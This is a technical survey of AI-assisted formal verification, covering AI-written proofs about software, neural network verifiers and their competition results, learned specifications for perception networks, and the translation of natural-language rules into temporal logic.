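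OpenNET reports that the attempts at proof also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude wrote patches for bugs it found. A proof that depended on a patch covers the patched code, so users benefit from it only once they install that version. EconoTimes says that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for tests that needed no changes to the code, the specifications it could not prove, and previously unreleased trusted components, so that others can check them.

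A no-crash theorem is weak, since even a useless decompressor that always returned an empty file would satisfy it. But trying to prove one for lean-zip's archive reader could have exposed the bug behind the crash kirancodes reported, because the theorem would have been false. Anthropic's project also included a stronger kind of proof. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for the format.

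### Signal's encryption code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of agents that proved security properties of code from the messaging app Signal. According to the company's paper, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the proofs cover the core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions.

People decided what the agents should prove, and the agents wrote the proofs in Lean. According to Schock's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the work took four weeks. DeepMind says comparable projects used to take teams of experts years. Kohli and Chaudhuri give the length as more than three million lines, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts it at about 6.5 million.

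Schock reports that people had to review only about 1% of the code base. If that refers to the Lean code, 1% is still tens of thousands of lines. An error in those lines could matter more than any error in the proofs, as with the definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups.

DeepMind tested its specification by putting two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the altered version was insecure. The test is useful because a specification that was too weak might have let the faulty versions pass. However, it covered only two bugs, both already known.

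The agents also verified only a small program built around Signal's library for setting up one-to-one sessions and exchanging messages, not the entire library. The proofs guarantee the security properties that DeepMind's team specified (Newzroom dot Africa, *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs*, 2026). In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that systems with that label can still have bugs.

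### When the proof is about a copy of the code

The proofs about Signal and the OSS-Fuzz libraries start from machine code. It is often easier to have a language model read the source code, write its own version in Lean, and prove theorems about that version. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, did this with the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Cherny used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. This led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations.

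Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a proof that the SDK is correct. The Lean version is Claude's interpretation of the original. Claude might leave out what happens after an error, or assume that two operations never overlap when they can, and Lean would still accept the proofs.

The benchmark SysMoBench tests how well language models can describe real systems in TLA+. One task was to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, the descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

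A translator program with proven rules would solve this problem, but building one takes a lot of work. It takes less work to run the original and the copy on the same inputs and compare the results. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) used this method for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Agents copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line, including details such as the way C's unsigned numbers return to zero after reaching their maximum. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work.

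By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review, and the project had covered about 16% of CPython and led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory. Comparing results on many inputs does not prove that a Lean version matches the original function exactly, so the theorems are certain only for the Lean versions. Anyone can confirm a bug, however, by running CPython itself.

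### Which of these proofs are about AI

Most of this work uses AI to verify ordinary software, such as the OSS-Fuzz libraries, Signal's library and CPython, rather than AI systems. The proofs would mean the same if a person had written them.

In some cases, as in Yao's benchmark, the model writes both the program and the proof. A programmer who gets code from an agent could also ask it for a proof, and would then have to review the specification instead of every line of code.

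The Agent SDK is also ordinary code, but it connects a model to tools. A proof about such code could establish, for instance, that every tool call is preceded by a permission check, but not which calls the model will request or whether the permitted ones are wise.

None of these proofs is about a model's weights or about what a model will do. Proof assistants can express such statements, at least for small networks. The example network's output is y = −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2), and a Lean user could state in one line that y is at most 0.25. The proof needs only one lemma, that n2 never outputs more than n1:

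ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ ReLU(x1) ≤ ReLU(2·x1)

The first inequality holds because x2 is never negative, and the second holds because doubling a number cannot lower its ReLU. So y is at most 0. The proof doesn't need bounds on individual neurons or splitting into cases.

A language model could plausibly find this lemma, but a large trained network may have no such simple relation between its neurons. A proof about it would then consist mainly of numerical bounds and case splits, which an ordinary verifier can compute much faster than a language model can write them. In that case, a language model may be more useful for writing the verifier and proving that every bound the verifier computes is valid.

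## Neural network verifiers written by AI

A language model wrote vibecheck, a neural network verifier that came second of 13 tools in the field's 2026 competition, behind alpha-beta-CROWN. Vibecheck's answers are not checked by a kernel the way Lean proofs are, so if the model made a mistake in the code that computes bounds, vibecheck could report an unsafe network as safe.

### The 2026 competition

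Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University made vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", which means that a person describes what a program should do and a model writes the code. The verifier combines several known methods, including bound propagation with tuned slopes, and adds a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that they describe as "maybe new".

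*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the competition's rules and results. The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 groups, called benchmarks. Each instance consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. Some instances used the ACAS Xu networks, and others used image classifiers, malware detectors or models that predict flows in power grids. The organizers ran all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost.

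The scoring was the same as in 2025, so one wrong answer, at minus 150 points, canceled fifteen correct ones, at 10 points each. "Unknown" earned nothing. The organizers then rescaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100. A tool with a negative total got 0. These are the results for six of the tools:

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs among them | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
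| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |

Wrong answers include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, which came last, had 955 wrong answers, and its developer partly blames a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples.

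SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that one of the organizers entered for comparison. It searches for a counterexample, tries bound propagation without splitting, and then stops. It still solved 46% of the instances, so a high number of solved instances is weak evidence by itself that a verifier is good. But vibecheck also did well on hard problems. On a benchmark of 80 instances about a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor's neural controller, alpha-beta-CROWN and vibecheck both solved every instance, and no other tool proved any.

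Bak's older verifier, nnenum, came 11th with 1,378 instances solved and 58 wrong answers. The comparison favors vibecheck because nnenum doesn't use a graphics processor and entered only 13 benchmarks. Even so, two people with a coding agent ranked above most of the other teams, in a field where some have worked for years.

### How much the penalties reveal

The scoring discourages guessing but doesn't require soundness. A tool that answers "proved" without a proof still gains points on average if more than 15 in 16 of those answers (93.75%) are correct.

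SobolBox, another entrant, works roughly this way. It samples inputs, searches around the most promising ones for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that a property holds if the range it found contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organizers still counted 204 of them as correct proofs and penalized the tool for only two answers in the main track. It got full marks on two benchmarks.

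An unsound verifier can also give a correct result by luck. The sign error described earlier makes a verifier report that the output y of the example network never exceeds −2/3. For the specification y ≤ 0.25, the faulty program reports "proved" and earns 10 points because the property happens to be true. The organizers would notice the error only on a false property, such as y ≤ −0.1, and only if another tool found a counterexample, such as x1 = x2 = 0.

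Few instances could have exposed a false proof by vibecheck, because it found a counterexample itself for most of the properties known to be false. The totals for each benchmark imply that there were at least 22 instances for which alpha-beta-CROWN found a counterexample and vibecheck didn't. Vibecheck received no penalty on any of them, but 14 were about networks that recognize traffic signs, where it proved no properties. The lack of known errors in its 1,947 proofs is therefore much weaker evidence of soundness than the number of proofs might suggest.

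On some benchmarks, a false proof would almost certainly go unnoticed. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark on small vision transformers, while the runner-up, alpha-beta-CROWN, proved 123. The benchmark excludes instances for which a standard attack finds a counterexample, so the other tools had little chance of contradicting ACT, and it got full marks. Its result may be a real advance, although ACT gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks. But in 2023 Marabou also reported proofs for every instance of this benchmark, and *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this result was unsound because of problems with an external solver.

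### Planting counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues responded by building networks with counterexamples that only they knew about. Many verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof, so a useful test needs a counterexample that the attack will miss.

To plant one, Zhou and colleagues take an input and pick a random point near the edge of the region around it. They also pick a wrong label for that point. They then train the network with two goals, to give the planted point its wrong label and to resist attacks everywhere else. For the first goal, they use the penalty

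max(0, s_right − s_wrong + λ)

where s_right and s_wrong are the network's scores for the right and wrong labels at the planted point, and λ is a small margin. The penalty is zero once the wrong label leads by λ. Without this limit, training would keep increasing the lead, which would make the point easier for an attack to find.

The two goals conflict, and learning to resist a new attack often made the network vulnerable to old ones again. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the network on the attacks from several recent rounds at once. They then ran a stronger attack and discarded every planted point it found. They also included ordinary inputs, so developers couldn't assume every property was false.

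The finished benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, so coding errors are not specific to programs written by language models.

The 2026 competition used a version with 60 instances. Vibecheck earned the top score with 14 proofs, 39 counterexamples and no errors. Alpha-beta-CROWN gave 14 proofs and found 45 counterexamples, but made its only main-track error here. The published totals do not show whether this was a false proof or an invalid counterexample. If alpha-beta-CROWN had answered "unknown" on that instance, its overall lead over vibecheck would have been about 93 points instead of 65. NeuralSAT made eight errors and scored 0.

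Another benchmark translates 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula is satisfiable, so the correct answer is known whether or not a counterexample exists. Vibecheck solved all 100. In a similar project summarized in The Brief (2026), Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues constructed instances with known answers and found several numerical tolerance problems and a bug in widely used verifiers.

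Developers can also test the bounds directly. ACT runs networks on sample inputs and checks whether the values fall within its computed bounds. This would catch the sign error even when the property is true, because the network's real output can exceed the false bound.

All these tests can prove that a verifier is unsound, but a verifier that passes them may still be unsound. The tests may also be less informative when a coding agent writes the verifier. Most of the competition's benchmarks date from earlier years, so an agent can rerun them and fix each failure until none remain. This removes the errors that the benchmarks reveal but may leave others.

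### Proving each rule sound

Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, had a language model write smaller pieces of a verifier and accepted only those that a solver could prove sound. The pieces are abstract transformers. An abstract transformer is a rule that takes bounds on the input of an operation and returns bounds on its output. For ReLU and intervals, the rule is

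[l, u] → [max(0, l), max(0, u)]

Interval arithmetic used this rule for both neurons of the example network. A transformer is sound if, for every input range, the output range contains the true result for every number in the input range. One soundness proof then covers the operation in every network that uses it.

Gu and colleagues mainly describe transformers for DeepPoly, a format that keeps an interval for each neuron together with a line above its value and a line below it. The user specifies an operation, such as a new activation function, and the format of the bounds. The search then runs in a loop:

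1. A language model proposes several transformers in a small language designed for the purpose. Its prompt includes the grammar of that language and two verified examples.
2. A program checks each candidate for mistakes such as undefined names, and a second model tries to repair any it finds.
3. A checker called ProveSound, built on the SMT solver Z3, either proves that a candidate is sound for every input range or returns a range for which it fails.
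4. If no candidate is sound, a cost function measures how far each one is from soundness. The best candidate so far goes into the next prompt, along with its cost and the ranges for which it failed.

To compute the cost, the program samples points from the failing ranges and measures how far the true output lies outside the proposed bounds. It gives more weight to points where the operation is steep, and takes the largest weighted error as the cost. This shows whether the model's proposals are getting closer to correct, which a pass or fail result would not.

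Gu and colleagues illustrate the loop with HardSigmoid, an activation function that equals 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and x/6 + 1/2 in between. They knew of no published DeepPoly transformer for it that was sound for every input range, so a model could not simply reproduce one. For an input range from l to u that extends past both −3 and 3, Llama 4 Maverick proposed the line (x − l)/(u − l) as both the upper and the lower bound.

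For the range from −4 to 4, this line is x/8 + 1/2. At x = 3 it equals 0.875 while HardSigmoid equals 1, so the upper bound is too low by 0.125. At x = −3 the lower bound is too high by the same amount. After weighting, the cost for this range is about 0.014. Another range, from −5 to 4, gave a cost of 0.023, the highest of the three ranges in the example, so that became the candidate's cost. One pair of lines that is sound for the range from −4 to 4 is

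(x + 3)/7 ≤ HardSigmoid(x) ≤ (x + 4)/7

The upper line touches the function at x = 3 and the lower one at x = −3, exactly where the first proposal failed.

The cost only guides the search. Because it relies on sampled points, it could miss a violation between them, but a candidate still has to pass ProveSound. The cost also doesn't measure precision. A transformer that always returned the bounds 0 and 1 would be sound and have a cost of zero, but be of little use for proving anything.

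Gu and colleagues report that their transformers are about as precise as handwritten ones for common nonlinear operations. For more complex operations, the method found sound and precise transformers that were new to the literature. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the search reaches a sound transformer in a finite number of steps. In practice, the search has a limit on attempts and can fail.

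A verifier can be unsound even if its transformers are sound. It could misread the specification, or its branch-and-bound code could skip a case. If it split the example network on n2 and skipped the case in which n2 is inactive, its answer could be wrong even though every bound it computed was valid. Vibecheck includes this surrounding code, and the competition tested the whole program. The proofs by Gu and colleagues give stronger guarantees than those tests, but they cover a much smaller part of a verifier.

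### Checking each answer

Another approach is to leave the verifier unproved and have it output a proof of each answer, which a separate program checks, as in proof-carrying code. This works for ReLU networks because, once a verifier has split a problem into enough cases, each case is a list of linear inequalities that contradict one another. By Farkas' lemma, one can always multiply such inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them up to get a plainly false statement, and those numbers serve as the proof.

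Suppose y could exceed 0.25 in the example network, and let r be the output of n1. A proof can split the problem on n2.

If n2 is inactive, y + r = 0. But y > 0.25 and r ≥ 0, so y + r > 0.25, which is a contradiction.

If n2 is active, y + r − x1 + x2 = 0. The known inequalities are y > 0.25, x2 ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and r − 2·x1 ≥ 0. Multiplying the last two by 1/2 and adding all four gives

y + r − x1 + x2 > 0.25

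which is again a contradiction. A checker needs to confirm only that the multipliers aren't negative, that the sums are right and that the cases cover everything.

The checker itself could have a bug. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover, and proved the checker sound (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). It should reject a false proof even if Marabou has bugs.

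Unlike a benchmark, this safeguard shows that a particular answer is right. But it covers only answers that come with a proof, and these proofs can be extremely long. Zhou and colleagues also point out that proof production has been tied to particular verifiers, so it can't be used to test most others. The competition doesn't yet require proofs, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Requiring them would have settled whether ACT really proved all 200 instances.

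### Exact and rounded arithmetic

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof because the organizers can run the network on the submitted input, but even this check depends on rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the specification by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In the example network, y never exceeds 0, so the property holds. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, the input x1 = x2 = 0 would count as a counterexample, because it gives y = 0, which is within the tolerance of violating the property.

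In 2026 the organizers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted region. If its output missed by at most 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organizers did not use that counterexample to penalize another tool's proof. They computed outputs with one fixed version of a standard program, which rounds, so different software could change an answer close to the boundary.

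Rounding can also invalidate a proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by 1 + |x|. It never decreases as x grows in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. For small x, the computer rounds 1 + |x| to coarser steps than x, so a tiny increase in x can make the denominator jump and the quotient fall.

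An abstract transformer for a function that never decreases can bound its output by evaluating it at the two ends of the input range. Z3 could prove this rule sound for SoftSign over the real numbers, but the deployed network could still produce a value slightly outside the bounds because of floating-point rounding. A proof checked with exact fractions has the same limitation.

Some verifiers account for rounding error when they compute bounds. PyRAT's developers say it does this on CPUs, but they don't claim the same for its faster mode on GPUs. The verifier *ny*, from alabsystems, keeps certified limits on the rounding error in every calculation that leads to a verdict. Manino and colleagues instead verify the network as software, in the finite-precision arithmetic it runs in. The result applies to that implementation, so changing the number format or the order of additions may require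 a new proof.

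## Specifications for neural networks learned from data

A sound verifier can prove only the property it is given. Engineers could write properties for the collision-avoidance networks because each input is a distance, an angle or a speed. But a pedestrian-detection network takes pixels as input, and nobody knows a formula that describes exactly the images that show a pedestrian. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to describe mathematically the range of images a real system might encounter. Researchers have therefore tried to learn this part of the specification from data.

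### What local robustness leaves out

Most network verification avoids the problem by proving only local robustness around images that already have labels. For a network F and an image x with label i, this means that

F(x′)[i] > F(x′)[j]

for every other label j and every image x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel. The formula needs no definition of a pedestrian.

A robustness specification also covers very few images. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) measured the distances between handwritten digits with the same label. Even the two most similar images of a digit differed by well over 0.05 in some pixel, and 0.05 was the largest per-pixel change (ε) in the 2021 verification competition. A verifier could therefore prove robustness around every training image without covering a single test image. A larger ε doesn't solve this, because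 the property soon becomes false. The network misread one image of a 1 as an 8 after changes of at most 0.2 per pixel.

Local robustness also treats all mistakes alike. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading a stop sign as "60 kph" is far more dangerous than reading it as "no passing". The paper's method lets the user name the dangerous label, then proves that changes to a chosen set of pixels cannot change the network's output to that label.

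People can write some richer rules by hand. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pictures of clothes and shoes with a rule that confusing two kinds of clothing, or two kinds of shoe, is better than confusing clothing with shoes. Marabou verified the rule for 97.4% of test instances, compared with 23.2% for robustness. But the rule still applies only within a small distance of a labeled image.

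### Learning which changes should not matter

Fog changes almost every pixel of a photograph without changing what it shows. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learned such changes from pairs of images, one of which is an altered version of the other. Their generator g takes an image x and a list of numbers z, and outputs an altered image. The learned perturbation set is

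S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

and the specification requires the classifier to give every image in S(x) the correct label for x. For g they used a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the difference between two images into z and to rebuild the altered image from it. They also defined a test of the set: for each real altered image, S(x) should contain a close match.

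In one experiment, the changes were 12 kinds of blur, weather effects and digital corruption in CIFAR-10 photographs, and ε limited the size of z to 3.9. When an attacker could pick any image in the learned set, an ordinary classifier labeled 17.8% of test images correctly. Training on corrupted photographs raised this to 37.2%, and training on images the attacker picked from the learned set raised it to 66.1%. A stronger attack could lower these figures, so they are not proven guarantees. The limit of 3.9 is the median size of z for the corrupted images, so about half of them had a larger z.

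Later work has used generators in proofs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts generative models of real-world changes into the formal specification. Earlier methods of this kind needed generators with piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU. The thesis extends these methods to generators with smooth activation functions.

### A generator in place of the camera

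For a vehicle's controller, the important property usually concerns the vehicle's position rather than the pixels in its camera image. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied an aircraft that taxis down a runway at 5 meters per second, guided by a camera on its wing. Its state is the lateral offset p from the centerline, in meters, and the heading error θ. A perception network estimates both from an image of 8 by 16 pixels. The controller sets the steering angle to −0.74 times the estimated offset minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error.

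To replace the camera, they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The generator G takes p, θ and two extra numbers, z, which stand for differences between images from the same position, such as how much of a centerline dash is visible. Feeding G's output into the perception network creates a single network with four inputs, which an existing verifier can handle. The specification has the form

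for every (p, θ) in a region and every z in a box, the steering angle computed from G(p, θ, z) lies in a given range

A three-pixel camera shows how such a proof works. Suppose the generator has a single z and produces

- left = 0.5 + 0.05p + 0.02z
- right = 0.5 − 0.05p
- top = 0.5 + 0.01θ

where p ranges from −5 to 5 meters, θ from −10 to 10 degrees, and z from −1 to 1. The perception network estimates the offset as 10·(left − right) and the heading error as 100·(top − 0.5). The specification requires the steering angle to be within 0.5 degrees of the correct angle for the true position.

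The offset estimate works out to p + 0.2z, and the heading estimate is exactly θ. The steering error is therefore

0.74 · 0.2 · |z| ≤ 0.148 degrees

which proves the property for every position, heading and z in these ranges.

Suppose a patch of tire rubber darkens the right pixel by 0.2. The offset estimate rises by 2 meters, and the steering angle is wrong by about 1.5 degrees. The generator cannot produce this image, because the left and right pixels in its images always add up to between 0.98 and 1.02, and here they add up to about 0.8. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it is still valid, and the verifier would never report this failure as a counterexample.

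Katz, Corso and colleagues divided an aircraft's possible states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each. They proved that if the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it ends up near the center within 16 seconds. If it starts near the edge and points outward, they could not rule out that it leaves the runway before getting there.

These proofs cover only what the generator learned from 10,000 flight-simulator images of a 200-meter stretch of one runway. After seeing the first results, Katz, Corso and colleagues noticed flawed images at the edges of z's range and cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. A narrower range makes the property easier to prove, so the cut could hide a real failure. To check, they measured how far each training image was from the closest image the generator could make for the same position, and found that the cut changed these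 distances little.

Later researchers disagree about whether a generator should have a z. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed it in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They argue that z has no physical meaning, so users must choose a wide range for it, and the verifier then considers images that the camera would never produce. Their generator makes one image per state, and its training rewards images that lead the controller to the same action as the real ones. On four control tasks, the verifier's bounds on the margin of safety were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But part of such a gain can come from proving less. Dropping z from the three-pixel camera would reduce the bound on the steering error from 0.148 to 0, because the proof would no longer cover the variation that z represents.

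In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) kept z but tied it to physical quantities such as lighting, so that a range of z corresponds to a range of conditions. On the runway task, their smallest model had 50,000 parameters and matched unseen images slightly better than the 2.76-million-parameter GAN from 2021. They also verified a car that brakes for an obstacle using color images, a task that had no published verification results. They proved 4,677 of 10,000 cells of starting distance and speed safe, found failures in 3,498, and had not yet analyzed most of the rest. All their images came from simulators, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates the model to a real camera.

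*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) computes bounds on each pixel from the geometry of the objects in the scene instead of using a learned generator. It applies these bounds to simple simulated tasks such as balancing a pole. Geng, Li and colleagues think geometric methods work well for structured scenes such as runways but work poorly elsewhere.

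### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng, Le and colleagues looked for a specification in the network's neuron activations. Images of the same digit can differ greatly in their pixels and still activate many of the same neurons. They define an activation pattern as a list of neurons that must be active and neurons that must be inactive, with the rest free to be either. In the example network, "n1 is inactive" is such a pattern, and every input that satisfies it gives y = 0.

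The pattern for a digit comes from running all its training images through the network. It lists a neuron as active if the neuron is active for at least a share δ of the images, and as inactive if the neuron is active for at most a share 1 − δ of them. The specification requires the network to label every input that follows the pattern for digit i as i, however far the input is from any training image.

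Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images follow it. For the digit 1, the test images divided as follows:

| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ at 0.99, Marabou proved that the network labels every possible input that follows the pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1, which the network had not seen in training. With δ at 1.00, the pattern was too loose. Even for inputs within 0.2 of a single image, Geng, Le and colleagues could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels.

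They call the verified pattern "to some extent" a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. But the pattern describes how one network responds, so retraining the network could change it, and an image of random noise that followed the pattern would also provably get the label 1. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) instead derives specifications for networks in computer systems from existing algorithms for the same task. These specifications can apply to more than one network, and engineers can check them against what they know about the task. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for smaller activation patterns, because a pattern with fewer neurons covers more inputs.

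### Concepts from a vision-language model

If a network labels a picture as a truck, it should have detected wheels more strongly than ears. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, write this rule as

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

To give "wheels" and "ears" a mathematical meaning, Mangal and colleagues use CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. They average the vectors of several captions about wheels to get a direction for that concept. A classifier has its own internal vectors, so they also learn a linear map (plus a constant) from these to CLIP's. The rule holds for an image if its mapped vector is closer in direction to "wheels" than to "ears".

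The classifier was a ResNet18 with 96.73% accuracy on a set of photographs with ten classes. Its last layer is linear, so a solver could check each rule within seconds by searching for a vector that breaks it. The proofs don't cover the earlier layers, so they apply to boxes of internal vectors rather than sets of images.

Mangal and colleagues found that the rules held only in small regions. In the results for trucks and cars, three boxes had no violations of any rule, but each contained only one point. The learned map also made mistakes. The classifier labeled one plane a ship. CLIP labeled it a plane when given the original image, but a ship when given the classifier's mapped vector. A proof that the classifier detected wheels could be wrong in the same way.

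### When the learned specification is wrong

A proof based on any of these specifications inherits the errors of the model that supplied the specification. If a generator makes images that never occur in reality, the verifier may fail to find a proof or may report an irrelevant counterexample. The 2025 thesis on robust deep learning argues that such failures are useful, because a person can inspect the counterexample to see whether the network or the generator is at fault. But if the generator cannot make some real images, the verifier does not check the network on them, and there may be no counterexample to reveal the error.

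Adding a margin of pixel noise around the generated images would cover real images close to them. Katz, Corso and colleagues left this to future work. With the three-pixel camera, the limit of 0.5 degrees allows an error of just under 0.006 in each pixel, but the tire mark changed one pixel by 0.2.

A different reply is to measure how often real inputs fall outside the specification. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) doubt that generative models are valid substitutes for the real environment. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, they put a statistical bound on the perception network's error instead of modeling the images.

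Conformal prediction uses recorded runs to bound the error in a new one. Suppose engineers record the largest offset error in each of 99 taxi runs under typical conditions. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so with at least 95% probability it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. If that value is 0.6 meters and the heading estimate is exact, the steering error stays within 0.74 · 0.6 = 0.444 degrees throughout the run, with the same probability. For N recorded runs and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error.

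Geng, Waite and colleagues divided the states into regions and computed a bound for each, which improved on using a single bound. They tested the method on a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill and gets its position from blurred images. The bounds held for 95.2% of 2,000 new runs, against a target of 95%. The computed ranges of possible states were about 21% narrower in total than with the best bounds that varied by time, but took 256 hours to compute instead of 48.

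The guarantee is much weaker than a proof for every case. To bound the risk at one in a million per run, engineers would need about a million recorded runs. The bound also fails to apply if the weather changes or an attacker chooses the images. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction differently, in a verifier that samples from a given input set when a full proof would take too long. The result is a probabilistic guarantee about that set, but it doesn't show whether the set matches real images.

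A runtime check can raise an alarm when an input lies outside the specification. Activation patterns suit this well because the network already computes its neurons' states. For the digit 1, the check would accept the 84% of test images that the proof covers and pass the rest to a person or a backup system. Mangal and colleagues suggested using concept rules in the same way, and *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) addresses runtime use.

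For the three-pixel camera, a check could require the sum of the left and right pixels to be between 0.98 and 1.02, which would catch the tire mark. But a misplaced stripe might brighten the left pixel by 0.1 and darken the right one by the same amount. The sum would not change, and the image would be identical to a normal one taken 2 meters to the side. No check on that image alone could detect the problem, so the aircraft would need other information, such as its position a moment earlier.

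## Specifications translated from natural language

People usually state in natural language what a program or an agent should do. Autoformalization is the machine translation of such requirements into formal statements. A language model is typically given the requirement, instructions about the formal language and perhaps a few worked examples, and outputs a formula. A verifier can then check a program or a plan against the formula.

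### One sentence, several formulas

Suppose an agent can search, log in and read records, one action at a time, and has to follow the rule "log in before reading any record". The model first picks out the basic events, *login* and *read*, and then connects them with operators. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a widely used language for such rules, has these operators among others:

- G p: p is true at every step.
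- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true.
- p W q: the same, except that q may never become true if p stays true forever.

A good translation of the rule is

(not read) W login

If the formula used U instead of W, an agent that only searches and never logs in would violate it, even though that agent has broken no rule.

The translation F read → F login is too weak. It requires only that if the agent ever reads a record, it also logs in at some point, so an agent that reads first and logs in afterwards satisfies it.

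Other translations hold vacuously. The model might translate "any record" as "every record" and write (not read_all) W login, where read_all is true when the agent reads every record in a single step. No tool does that, so read_all is never true. Every possible sequence of actions therefore satisfies the formula, and a verifier would report "proved" for any agent.

The same rule becomes a precondition in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes tasks for planners (programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal). A PDDL domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Reading requires the fact logged-in, which only the login action makes true. If the model wrongly includes logged-in in the initial state, the planner can skip the login.

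In Lean, the plan could be a list and the rule a statement about positions in it:

for every i, if plan[i] = read, then plan[j] = login for some j < i

If the model writes "and" instead of "if … then", the statement requires every step to be a read with a login before it. No login can come before the first step, so only an empty plan satisfies the statement.

All these wrong versions are syntactically valid, meaning that software can parse them. It is much harder to establish semantic correctness, which means that the formula captures the intended requirement.

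### From fixed patterns to free text

Early tools gave the model fewer chances to make errors. According to Dantas and colleagues, NL2LTL, a Python package from 2023, matched each instruction to one of a set of fixed patterns and took the formula from that pattern. Another 2023 tool, nl2spec, accepted unrestricted text. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, explain that nl2spec made the model list which fragment of the sentence each part of the formula came from. A user could then correct one of these "sub-translations" without rewriting the whole formula.

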